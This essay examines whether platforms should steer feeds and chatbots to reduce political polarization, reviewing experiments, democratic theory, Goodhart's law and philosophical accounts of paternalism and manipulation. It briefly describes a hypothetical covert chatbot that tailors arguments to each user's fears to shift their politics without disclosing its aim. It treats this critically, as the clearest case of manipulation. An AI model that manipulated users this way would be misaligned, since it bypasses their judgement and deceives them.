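*Toward a Theory of Pernicious Polarization and How It Harms Democracies* (McCoy and Somer, 2019) calls polarization "pernicious" when it splits a society into two mutually distrustful camps. The paper compares eleven cases and finds that no social division or type of political system explained it. Instead, politicians mobilized voters by demonizing their opponents, who either did the same or failed to find a better response. *Political Sectarianism in America* (Finkel, Bail and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can lead people to abandon democratic rules. If people see their opponents as alien, dislike them and consider them immoral, losing an election can feel like a threat to their existence, and they may excuse almost anything that prevents a loss.

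McCoy and Press (2022), in *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?*, counted how often democracy declined under such polarization. They used ratings from country experts, who score from 0 to 4 how far politics divides each society into hostile camps. They found 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy scored at least 3 for two years or more.

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
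| Polarization fell below 3 and the country kept its democratic rating | 16 |
| Polarization stayed high and the country kept its democratic rating | 10 |
| The country's democratic rating fell | 26 |

In 23 of the last 26 episodes, the country became authoritarian. In Thailand in 2006, for example, the security forces intervened after polarization paralysed the government. In Turkey and Poland, leaders stirred up division to win power, then claimed they had to restrict democracy to overcome their opponents.

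McCoy and Press do not claim that polarization caused these declines, although they cite earlier research that found it strongly correlated with democratic decline one to five years later. Their count also leaves out democracies that were never this polarized, so it can't show whether polarized democracies decline more often than others. Leaders who already intend to dismantle a democracy may also polarize it as a tactic, and if so, reducing polarization would make that tactic less available without changing what they intend.

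This research also measures something different from the feeling thermometer. McCoy said in an interview with the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation before the 2024 US election that pernicious polarization describes a whole country rather than individual attitudes. The countries that escaped it often did so through institutions. Brazil's legislature removed a president after a corruption scandal, a Colombian court stopped a president from seeking a third term, and Bolivia's politicians negotiated a settlement. A company could raise the average thermometer rating without making any of these events more likely.

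### Do warmer feelings strengthen democratic norms?

*Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* describes the question in its title as "hotly debated". Surveys cannot settle it, because people who dislike their opponents may differ from others in many other ways. So researchers have run experiments that try to change people's feelings toward opponents, to see whether their political attitudes change too.

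*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five such experiments. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a game with a partner they believed supported the other party. The partner received some money and could send part of it to the participant. The researchers tripled whatever the partner sent, and the participant decided how much to return. Participants were randomly assigned a partner who either sent a large share every time or sent nothing.

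Participants who met a trusting partner became much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable with the idea of dealing with its supporters. Across five experiments with 12,341 participants, Broockman and colleagues reversed the equivalent of three decades of change in affective polarization. But they found no effect on support for democratic norms or on estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths. Reducing polarization also made little difference to how participants judged their own representatives in Congress after seeing how they had voted. The pattern was the same in the fifth experiment, which replaced the game with corrections of false beliefs about the other party and an exercise about a friend who supported it.

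*Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes* (Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023) tested three established treatments on 8,385 people. *Scientific American* reports that simple online exercises easily reduced hostility, but that the reduction did not protect against undemocratic attitudes.

These experiments may understate the effects of a lasting change. A generous stranger in a game can raise a thermometer rating in minutes, but hostility that has grown for 30 years comes with habits, friendships and beliefs that the game doesn't change. Broockman and colleagues also measured only immediate outcomes, and their treatments mainly reduced hostility, so they could have missed damage that an increase would cause and a brief reduction would not repair.

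The United States may also be unusual. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* summarizes an experiment in nine democracies in which researchers told some participants that people across political divides have a lot in common and asked them to list three similarities. Where the exercise worked, it made participants 3 to 10 points warmer towards their opponents. Except in the United States, participants also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles. Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that "too much polarization is dangerous".

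The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Listing similarities can make opponents seem less threatening, which might strengthen support for their rights whether or not people like them more. The results also varied between countries. Italians became warmer towards their opponents but less democratic on several measures. Across the nine countries, the exercise did not change support for aggression.

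### Twenty-five treatments compared

The best evidence on whether these attitudes move together comes from Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They collected 252 proposals for short online treatments from researchers and activists, and tested 25 of them on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans.

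They measured animosity by combining thermometer ratings of the other party with how much of 50 cents participants gave to one of its supporters. They also asked about support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and for violence against opponents. All three scales ran from 0 to 100. Twenty-three treatments significantly reduced animosity, by as much as 10.5 points, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for violence. In the table, "reduced" and "increased" mean statistically significant changes.

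| Treatment | Animosity | Undemocratic practices | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article saying that most people in both parties are tired of polarization | −10.22 | Increased | No significant change |
| Video about democratic collapse | Reduced | −4.74 | +2.29 |
| Survey data showing that few opponents support undemocratic actions | Reduced | −5.76 | −1.62 |
| Video of people learning that opponents are less extreme and dehumanize them less than they thought | Reduced | −2.24 | −2.79 |
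| Advertisement in which rival candidates promise to respect an election result | Reduced | −2.17 | −2.00 |

The video about democratic collapse showed unrest and police repression in countries such as Venezuela, Russia and Turkey, and ended with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It made participants less hostile and less willing to support undemocratic practices, but it raised support for violence to about a fifth above the control group's average of 10.8. A company that tracked only animosity would have counted the video as a success. The increase in support for violence came from the most conservative Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that they may have reacted to the Capitol footage, because many Republicans regard the attack as a legitimate protest.

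Voelkel and colleagues then compared the effects of all 25 treatments. How much a treatment lowered animosity was almost unrelated to how much it lowered support for violence (a correlation of −0.02) and only weakly related to how much it lowered support for undemocratic practices (0.25). Academics who study polarization had predicted a correlation of 0.46 for both.

With only 25 treatments, these correlations are imprecise. If we assume the treatments are independent, the 95% interval around −0.02 runs from about −0.41 to 0.38, which excludes the academics' prediction but not a moderate correlation. The treatments also changed support for violence by at most a few points, and random error in such small effects pushes a correlation towards zero.

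Animosity was more closely related to voting. Treatments that reduced it more also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for a candidate from their own party who had broken democratic rules (0.56). Voelkel and colleagues think this is because abandoning such a candidate helps the other party, so it matters how much a voter dislikes that party. But among the treatments that worked mainly by reducing animosity, only the four strongest had a significant effect on this willingness, and each of them lowered animosity by at least 9 points. The redesigned feeds in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 points.

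The effects also faded, and after two weeks only 32% of the effect on animosity and 7% of the effect on undemocratic practices remained. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that feed algorithms might do better because they can repeat a message. Their results imply that a company trying to protect democracy should choose a message by its effect on democratic attitudes, because the message that most improves feelings may not improve those attitudes.

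### When a movement needs conflict

Even if hostility did weaken democratic norms, reducing it could do more harm than good. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King explained that the US civil rights movement used non-violent protest to create tension, so that communities that had refused to negotiate over segregation would have to face the issue. He criticized white moderates for preferring "a negative peace which is the absence of tension". In 1966, Gallup found that 63% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of him. A company running a national feed at the time to reduce hostility over segregation would have had a reason to show people less of his campaign.

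McCoy and Somer accept that polarization can strengthen democracy by giving voters clearer choices and helping excluded groups win representation. But established elites often respond with a backlash, and the challengers may then change the rules to protect themselves. Whether the result is reform or decline depends on how both sides behave, so a company can't tell which is happening by measuring division alone.

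Political theorists known as agonists go further and treat conflict as a permanent part of democracy. Chantal Mouffe, the best-known of them, wants opponents to treat each other "not as enemies to be destroyed, but as adversaries" (quoted in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute). Each side tries to win while recognizing the other's right to do the same. In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Sax applies this idea to news recommenders. He argues that research on these systems relies mostly on theories of how to resolve disagreement rationally, and neglects the possibility that some conflicts cannot be resolved but can be made productive.

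Agonism would protect the civil rights movement's right to make demands that its opponents could not accept. It is less neutral than it may seem, though. Officials who stopped Black citizens from voting were refusing to treat them as legitimate adversaries. A feed built on Mouffe's principle could therefore host both sides of an argument about school funding, but it would have to oppose excluding citizens from politics.

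*Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) responds to an early proposal for bridging-based ranking and objects to the use of a metric. Austin Clyde worries that an algorithm optimized hard enough for a bridging score would learn to soften or silence dissenting views, because removing a disagreement bridges it completely. He asks whether campaigners would have to tone down bad news about the climate. He also shares Lazar and Manuali's concern that people gain little from agreement a machine has worked out for them.

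Simple bridging tends to demote controversial topics, which supports Clyde's warning. A demand for equal voting rights in Mississippi in 1963 would have won little approval from white segregationists, so a ranking based on diverse approval would have placed it below a vaguer appeal for goodwill. But every feed that ranks posts uses some metric, and Clyde agrees that the current ones serve democracy badly. His argument is stronger as a case for limiting what a metric may do. He points out that basic rights are hard to express as quantities to maximize. A company could instead treat them as fixed rules that the ranking must obey, whatever the effect on its score.

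### The irony of harmony

Friendly contact can also weaken a movement from within. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) assigned participants to two groups and gave one the power to distribute extra course credits. The groups first met to discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the powerless group expected a fairer share if they had discussed what the groups had in common, but the powerful group gave them less than they expected.

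Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer were less supportive of social change towards equality. This result is a correlation, so it may be that people who wanted less change sought more contact.

Later research suggests that contact affects the two sides differently. In *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support for social change*, Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 12,997 people in 69 countries. Contact was generally associated with less support for change among disadvantaged groups but more among advantaged ones. In a segregated town, friendly contact might therefore have made some Black residents less inclined to protest and some white residents more inclined to support the protests. Whether the movement gained would depend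 on which group's support it needed more.

Like the friendly discussions, the treatments that reduced animosity most in the megastudy presented likeable opponents or stressed a shared identity. This matters less for Democrats and Republicans, who regularly take power from each other, than for groups with a lasting difference in power. A company that applied one method to every divide would miss that distinction.

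### What disagreement contributes to knowledge

Disagreement can also help a society discover what is true. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be right, or partly right, and that even a false one is useful because people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) examines a version of this idea with a mathematical model. Scientists in the model choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the method that looks better so far, and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take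 longer to agree but more often settle on the better method.

For example, suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. A laboratory that tries the new treatment on ten patients has a 17% chance of curing four or fewer and wrongly concluding that it is worse. If four other laboratories accept that result without running their own trials, doctors lose the better treatment. If all five run separate trials before comparing results, the chance that all five are misled is about 1 in 8,000.

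Zollman's title refers to "transient" diversity because the disagreement has to end eventually. In his model, scientists with both few connections and extreme initial beliefs may never agree, so some keep using the worse method.

The civil rights movement benefited from this kind of variety. Some of its organizations relied on lawsuits and others on boycotts or sit-ins, and they could learn from each other's results. Whether Black Americans deserved equal rights was a different kind of question. Mill would have let segregationists argue their case, but prolonging that dispute harmed people who could not vote while it lasted.

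Mill and Zollman give a company reasons not to aim for consensus, but no reason to preserve hostility. Scientists can test rival theories without hating each other, and people may refuse to look at evidence from opponents they despise.

### Changing how people fight

Peacebuilders, who help divided societies avoid violence, have an answer to many of these objections. In *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, Hendrix (2021) interviewed Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who wants platforms to adopt conflict transformation. This approach accepts conflict as a normal part of social change and tries to make it less destructive, rather than trying to end it as conflict resolution does. Stray describes democracy in these terms, as an arrangement for voting "instead of hitting each other with sticks".

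A company could train a classifier on people's judgements of which conversations are productive, then use it to promote productive ones. Stray would judge an argument by whether people come to understand where they disagree and keep their respect for each other, not by whether they agree. There is some evidence that platforms can change how people argue. In one experiment he cites, a three-line notice about the rules of a science forum nearly halved the comments that moderators had to delete.

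When Hendrix raised the objection about racial justice, Stray replied that a democracy needs a "just peace", because conflicts return if nobody addresses the injustice behind them. He also argued that people who cannot describe any legitimate concern on the other side have probably lost touch with that side, which makes both peace and justice harder.

Much of the civil rights movement would pass Stray's test, since King's followers trained themselves in nonviolence and appealed to the conscience of their opponents. But a feed can adopt only part of conflict transformation, because it can make arguments about segregation more respectful without being able to repeal a segregation law. If a company improved the tone of the debate while the law stayed in force, it would risk producing the negative peace that King criticized.

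The Knight essay, which Stray co-wrote, also says that platforms should not judge which side in a political conflict is right. That protects users from a company's political preferences, but it leaves the company with little to say when one side wants equal rights and the other wants to deny them.

### Goodhart's law

A company that accepts Stray's goal still needs a metric for it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people start using it for control. This observation, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure of respectful disagreement.

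Suppose a feed contains 1,000 political posts. Half have a civil tone, and 400 of these 500 show real respect for opponents. All the uncivil posts are contemptuous. A civil tone is a fairly good sign of respect, because 80% of civil posts are respectful. The company starts to promote posts with a civil tone, and the writers of 300 uncivil posts respond by wording their contempt politely. The feed now contains 800 civil posts, of which the same 400 are respectful. The company's measure, the number of civil posts, has risen by 60%, but the number of respectful posts has not changed, and the share of civil posts that are respectful has fallen from 80% to 50%.

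Measures of hostility, such as the feeling thermometer, also don't show why hostility fell. *Beyond Observational Relationships* (Gidron, Adams and colleagues, 2025) presents experimental evidence from ten countries that disputes over policy cause affective polarization. An algorithm that only has to reduce hostility can therefore succeed by hiding the disputes, which may be easier than teaching people to discuss them well.

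A company could add measures, such as the share of political posts in the feed and the range of positions they express, and reject any change that reduced them. This would prevent the shortcuts its staff had thought of. It could also ask new groups of people to judge whether random samples of posts were respectful, and keep their answers out of the algorithm's training. In the example, they would find only half of the civil posts respectful, which would show the company that its measure had failed. Such checks work best if the company optimizes gently and stops often, because a strongly optimized system will find the remaining shortcuts faster than people can audit them.

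### Other possible targets

The objections are stronger against some targets than others. For five targets, the table shows how a justified protest movement might affect the measure and how a company could improve it without achieving the target's purpose.

| Target | Likely effect of a justified protest movement | Way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Falls, at least for a time | Hide minority positions |
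| Civility | Falls if protesters or their opponents are angry | Reward polite contempt |
| Trust | Falls as people learn about mistreatment | Hide evidence of misconduct |
| Accurate beliefs about opponents | Can rise | Ask only questions with reassuring answers |
| Non-violence | Depends on how each side behaves | Hide protests that others might attack |

Reducing affective polarization might increase political trust. Kelly (2025) found that countries with more affective polarization have less political trust, while ideological polarization is largely unrelated to it, and his survey experiment suggests that polarization is a cause of the distrust. But trust is only useful when the people being trusted deserve it. The powerless participants in Saguy and colleagues' experiment trusted the other group more after a friendly conversation, but that trust was misplaced. Black citizens in Mississippi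 in 1960 had good reason to distrust the officials who registered voters.

Aiming for accurate beliefs about opponents avoids this problem because success doesn't depend on harmony. For example, a company could ask users what share of the other party would support ignoring an election result, and compare their guesses with a survey of that party. If users guess 50% and the true figure is 20%, their error is 30 points. If support in the other party later rises to 50%, the same guess becomes correct, and the company has no reason to persuade anyone that their opponents are harmless.

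Two of the treatments that corrected such beliefs also improved all three main outcomes in the megastudy. Others did less well. One that told participants their opponents would not welcome disasters, such as large numbers of COVID-19 deaths, to win an election reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. A company would have to test each correction, and should let outsiders choose the test questions so that it could not pick only those that make its corrections look good.

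Non-violence is the target with the widest support. King, Mouffe and Stray could all endorse it, and it leaves people free to disagree and even to dislike each other. But it is hard to measure. Average support for violence can miss the small minority who are dangerous, and counting violent incidents can give a company a reason to hide peaceful protests. In Birmingham in 1963, the police used dogs and fire hoses against peaceful protesters. If a company's algorithm had learned only that protests led to violence, it could have reduced the count by hiding the protests. The company would need to record who committed the violence, and aim to reduce support for the attacks without reducing the reach of the people attacked.

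## Is steering people for a collective goal paternalistic or manipulative?

Even a well-chosen target, such as reducing support for political violence, would require a company to change people's attitudes, and some of those people would object. Critics usually call such steering paternalistic or manipulative. It is often not paternalistic, because the company acts mainly to benefit people other than those it steers. Whether it is manipulative depends on whether it gives people reasons they can assess and whether it would still work if they knew about it.

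### Whose good the steering serves

Ann uses a social network and despises the party she votes against. The company that runs the network changes her feed so that she will despise the party less. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism. The change must interfere with Ann's liberty or autonomy, the company must make it without her consent, and the company must make it only because it believes the change will be good for her.

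A company that steers users to make elections safer, or to spare other users abuse, does not meet the last condition, because it isn't acting for the good of the people it steers. Dworkin gives the example of nudging building managers to install lift buttons in braille, which helps blind visitors rather than the managers. Joel Kaplan's complaint that Facebook's civility proposals were "paternalistic" was therefore accurate only if Facebook meant them to benefit the users it steered.

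A reordered feed also might not interfere with Ann's liberty, since she can still read whatever she likes. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with a person's decision-making, and a feed designed to change Ann's attitudes could meet that definition.

Some steering would be paternalistic. The company might steer Ann because it believes that despising strangers makes her unhappy, or because it wants to improve her character for her own sake, which Dworkin calls moral paternalism. If it demotes insults to protect readers who would happily read them, it limits the writers for the readers' good. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism because it restricts more people than it protects. Many companies would have several of these motives at once, and Dworkin acknowledges that the word "only" in his definition makes mixed motives hard to classify.

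But Ann may object just as much to steering that is not paternalistic. A paternalist can at least tell her that it acted for her sake. If the company acted for the sake of others, she can complain that it used her mind as a means to its own goal and changed her attitudes without appealing to her judgement.

Using people for others' benefit is not always wrong. Governments tax Ann to build roads she will never drive on, but she can pay the tax, still think it unjust and vote against it. By contrast, if a company softens her view of the opposing political party, it changes the judgement she would use to assess both parties and the company's own policy.

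The philosopher Massimo Renzo, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), argues that manipulators use another person's ability to make decisions to serve their own ends. He thinks this is true even when someone manipulates Ann to help her reach a goal she already has, because the manipulator still doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. On his view, a company can't defend manipulating Ann just by showing that she shares its goal.

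A campaigner who talks Ann into changing her vote also wants her to serve the campaigner's goal. Few people would say that the campaigner has wronged her, since she can examine the arguments and reject them. So her complaint that the company used her depends largely on whether it bypassed her judgement.

### Helping people believe the truth

Steering may seem easier to defend if it makes Ann's beliefs more accurate. In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman called it "epistemic paternalism" when someone who controls what an audience hears substitutes their own judgement for the audience's to help it reach the truth. His main example was the courtroom, where judges sometimes keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors because they expect jurors to give those crimes too much weight.

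Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's book *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) defends the practice under strict conditions. The evidence must make it highly likely that the interference will leave some people better informed and nobody worse informed, and moral or other reasons must not count against interfering. He doubts that people will voluntarily correct their biases, because most are too confident that they have none.

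Few feeds would meet this standard. The Add News method in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news, so a company could not cite it to justify adding news without asking. Correcting Ann's beliefs about her opponents is more promising, because the company can check those beliefs against a survey. But telling users that most of their opponents respect elections could mislead someone whose estimate was already accurate, and Ahlstrom-Vij's condition does not allow the company to make that person's beliefs less accurate in order to improve Ann's.

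Aiming for accuracy can also conflict with aiming for harmony. Suppose that 4% of the posts by accounts Ann follows insult the other party. Ranking by engagement raises the share in her feed to 10%, while ranking to reduce hostility lowers it to 1%. If she judges how common insults are by what she sees, both feeds mislead her. A company that wanted her beliefs to be accurate would aim for 4%, even if 1% made her feel warmer toward the other party.

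The comparison with jurors has limits. Jurors have accepted a public duty, and lawyers for both sides can challenge a judge's decision to exclude evidence. Ann was only looking at her phone, and nobody argues on her behalf when an algorithm removes a post. Many political questions, such as how much immigration a country should allow, depend on values as well as facts, so the company can't settle them by appealing to the truth.

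### Nudging people towards their own goals

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a milder approach called libertarian paternalism. They recommend steering people towards goals they already have while leaving every option open. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension scheme by default and let them leave whenever they want. This is libertarian because nobody has to save, and paternalistic because the employer is trying to help its staff.

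Dworkin points out that libertarian paternalism concerns people's means, not their ends. If Ann wishes that politics made her less angry, a calmer feed could help her, just as being enrolled in a pension by default helps someone who wants to save. If she thinks the other party deserves her anger, a company that calms her feed is trying to change her goal, and libertarian paternalism doesn't support that.

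In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepts nudging but objects to justifying it by people's supposed irrationality. He argues that doing so blames individual minds for society's problems, ignores the institutions that profit from steering people, and wrongly suggests that education is hopeless. His objection is especially relevant to social media. If a company's algorithm has been showing Ann extra insults, her hostility is a weak justification for the company to manage her.

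### When influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as a decision-maker. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. They do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels are visible and encourage people to think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is a less clear case, since it works through a bias that customers may not notice.

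Sunstein's book *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as presumptively wrong but sometimes justified, for example when a doctor uses it to protect a patient from a serious health risk. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a summary of his definition, describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Unlike the definition by Susser and colleagues, this one could include influence that people notice, such as relentless pressure.

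Others define manipulation as trickery that gives someone a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention. On one such account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. It therefore matters whether steering makes people's emotions suit the situation better or worse. Reducing Ann's anger may correct a mistake if she hates her opponents for things they never did, but it may create one if she is angry because officials are preventing people from voting.

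Digital systems make steering harder to detect. Customers in a cafeteria can all see where the salad is, but two users of an adaptive chatbot may not realize that it gave them different versions of the same answer. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump, which is the same for every driver, with Google Maps, which revises its directions whenever a driver ignores them. She uses the term "hypernudge" for digital guidance that constantly adjusts the choices a person sees in response to their behaviour, sends data back to its designers and takes account of trends across the population. A hypernudge can reach millions of people at once. A company with a population-level target would need all of these abilities.

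In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy challenges the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning, arguing that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms designed to respond to reasons of that kind. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably helps people deliberate better. Judging a claim partly by its source probably qualifies. So a feed that shows Ann that a politician she trusts has accepted an election result may give her a good reason to accept it too.

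The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that the nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. Levy saw no cause for particular concern in this.

A feed could easily create such circumstances, because the company chooses which reasons Ann sees. Suppose only two of her party's 50 leading politicians accept the election result, and the feed shows her those two and hides the other 48. Each post is real testimony from someone she trusts, but the selection gives her a false idea of what her party thinks. Levy's argument can therefore justify an individual post without justifying the ranking that selected it.

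### Four ways to make Ann less hostile

The company could demote insults about the other party or add news articles from outlets that support that party. It could offer a chatbot that tells users it will argue for moderation. It could also build one that never mentions this goal but frames its arguments to fit each user's fears and loyalties.

| Method | Could Ann easily notice it? | Does it exploit a weakness? | Does it give her reasons? |
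|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting insults | No, unless the company tells her | No, and it may protect her from one | Hardly any |
| Adding opposing news | Yes, though not necessarily the purpose | Not if the selection is fair | Yes, if the articles are accurate |
| Open chatbot | Yes | Not if it argues honestly | Yes |
| Covert chatbot | No | Yes, if it plays on her fears | Sometimes, but it picks them for their effect |

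**Demoting insults** is usually invisible, and most participants in the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no change. But it does not exploit a weakness in the way that Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires. If insults hold Ann's attention even when she would prefer not to read them, demoting them may help her use her own judgement. Demotion is more troubling when it distorts her picture of what people are saying, or when the algorithm mistakes harsh but fair criticism for an insult.

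**Adding opposing news** leaves more to Ann's judgement, because she can see each article, disagree with it or scroll past. But she may like it less, since people in the trial who saw added posts reported worse experiences. A company that judged its methods only by user satisfaction would therefore tend to choose the method users cannot see.

**The open chatbot** comes closest to ordinary persuasion, but it could still mislead Ann after announcing its aim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that settings which make a chatbot more persuasive can also make it less accurate, and Ann could not check every claim during a conversation. A company that trains a chatbot only to change minds could therefore end up manipulating people who know its aim.

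A chatbot that covertly tries to change users' opinions is the clearest case of manipulation. It might tell Ann, who fears crime, that a moderate immigration policy would restore order, and tell her neighbour, who cares about fairness, that the same policy would treat migrants decently. Both statements could be true, but the chatbot picked them because they were likely to persuade, and neither user knows that it was trying to change their mind.

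On two views of manipulation, a company that rewards a chatbot for changing attitudes and never checks how it does so cannot excuse itself by saying that the system learned those frames from data and its engineers didn't choose or know about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, the philosopher Michael Klenk considers influence manipulative if the influencer disregards whether it reveals reasons to the person. A related proposal would blame designers who did not take enough care to prevent manipulative methods.

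Covert steering also had far less effect than open persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. A company that argued openly would lose little influence over each person it reached, but it would have to persuade people to start the conversation.

### "No ranking is neutral"

Every feed has to put something first, and even chronological order favours people who post often. Sunstein uses this kind of argument to defend nudging in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025), a chapter of his book. He argues that it is pointless to object to designing how choices are presented as such, because nobody can avoid it, but reasonable to object to particular nudges.

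The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation answers a stronger version of this defence with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps one of them, a rival for the job, out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what he did. Likewise, a company can't justify choosing a political effect on Ann by pointing out that any ranking would have had some effect.

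But a company can still be at fault if it leaves its algorithm alone. *SHAPE*, a framework for judging influence (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), discusses the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Under this doctrine, the company needs a good purpose that outweighs the side effect. If it knows that its ranking makes users more hostile and keeps the ranking mainly to sell more advertising, it may have no such purpose.

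The lack of a neutral ranking is therefore a good reason to correct harm that the company's own product causes, but a much weaker reason to change attitudes that users brought with them. The company would often struggle to tell the two apart, because it rarely knows what Ann would have thought without the product.

### "Each effect is tiny"

If Ann complains, the company could tell her that redesigned feeds change attitudes only slightly, and that one conversation with a friend might have influenced her more.

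Companies have a reason to steer people because small effects on individuals can add up to a large collective effect. Suppose a feed makes each of 40 million voters half a percentage point more likely to vote yes in a referendum. Ann, one of those voters, has only a 1 in 200 chance of switching, so the feed almost certainly won't change her vote. But it will switch about 200,000 votes from no to yes, which changes the margin by 400,000. If the company counts that total effect as a success, it can't answer Ann's objection by citing only the small effect on her.

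Steering a population can be compared to theft. Somebody who takes one cent from each of 100 million bank accounts has stolen a million dollars, even though no customer would notice the loss. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that some manipulation, such as hiding a fee or automatically enrolling people in programmes that take their money and time, is a form of theft. He recommends that the law start by banning such extreme practices, because a general ban would be vague and might cover too much.

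The comparison doesn't prove that reducing hostility is wrong, because being slightly less hostile may not be a loss. If 40 million people hear an honest argument and 200,000 change their vote, nobody has grounds for complaint just because the result is large. Whether the plan as a whole was acceptable depends on what the company set out to do to the population and by what method. The size of the effect on Ann may determine how much the company owes her in particular, but not whether the plan was acceptable.

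### "We would be happy to announce it"

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that principles of justice should be ones that people can accept while knowing that everyone else knows them too. Thaler and Sunstein turned this publicity condition into a test for nudges in *Nudge* (2008), arguing that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public.

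The test would rule out many uses of the covert chatbot. Few companies would want to announce that their assistant studies each user's fears to make that user's politics more moderate. A company could much more easily defend demoting insults.

But even if the company would be willing to announce its policy, Ann can't object, change her settings or leave in response unless it actually tells her. In *Fueling the Fire*, Barrett, Hendrix and Sims (2021) want platforms to adjust their algorithms to reduce polarization more systematically. They insist that platforms disclose what they are doing, how, and what content they might block, because users may otherwise suspect them of manipulating politics.

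Actually announcing the policy may not be enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism describes a government that announces it will put subliminal health messages in television programmes. Sunstein thinks this would satisfy his transparency requirement but could still be manipulative. Viewers would know about the policy but couldn't notice or resist any particular message. In Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' terms, the government has disclosed its intent, but the means remain secret while they operate. A blog post announcing that a chatbot "encourages moderation" would have the same flaw.

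Public approval can also be a poor guide to whether a method is fair. Dworkin cites experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the left usually supported nudges when the examples served a liberal agenda and opposed them when the examples served a conservative one. People on the right did the opposite. A company could reduce this bias by describing the same method to several groups, giving it a liberal aim for some and a conservative aim for others. If people accept covert framing only when it helps their side, they are approving of the aim rather than the method.

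A better test is whether the feed still influences people who know what it does. The company could give the new feed to everyone in an experiment and tell a random half exactly what it does and why. Dworkin suggests that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew about it and it would then stop working. So if the feed affected only the uninformed half, it would probably depend on concealment. But in a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option was just as effective when people knew that it had been made the default because defaults usually influence choices.

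This test isn't perfect, because an announcement could irritate some users enough to cancel the effect of an honest feed. It could also miss manipulation that works on people who know about it, such as pressure or an overwhelming series of false claims.

### Volunteers and everyone else

The company could also point out that users can opt out. This gives Ann some protection, but if she doesn't know about the new feed, we can't infer anything about what she wants from the fact that she hasn't left it. Even if she does know, she may stay just because people tend to stick with the default, which is partly why defaults work. The company can't rely on that tendency to keep Ann in the feed and then treat her staying as consent.

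Leaving may also be hard. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, argues that users usually do not give informed consent to these systems, because online services often make them accept all the terms or go without. If Ann's friends and local news are all on one network, she may accept its terms for their sake. Yeung likewise doubts that notice and individual consent are enough to make hypernudges legitimate, because the companies know and control so much more than their users do.

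Varshney proposes measuring autonomy directly with psychological questionnaires, including one on how easily people feel others can control them. This could identify systems that users find overbearing. It would be less useful for detecting hidden influence, since users who don't notice the steering may feel completely free.

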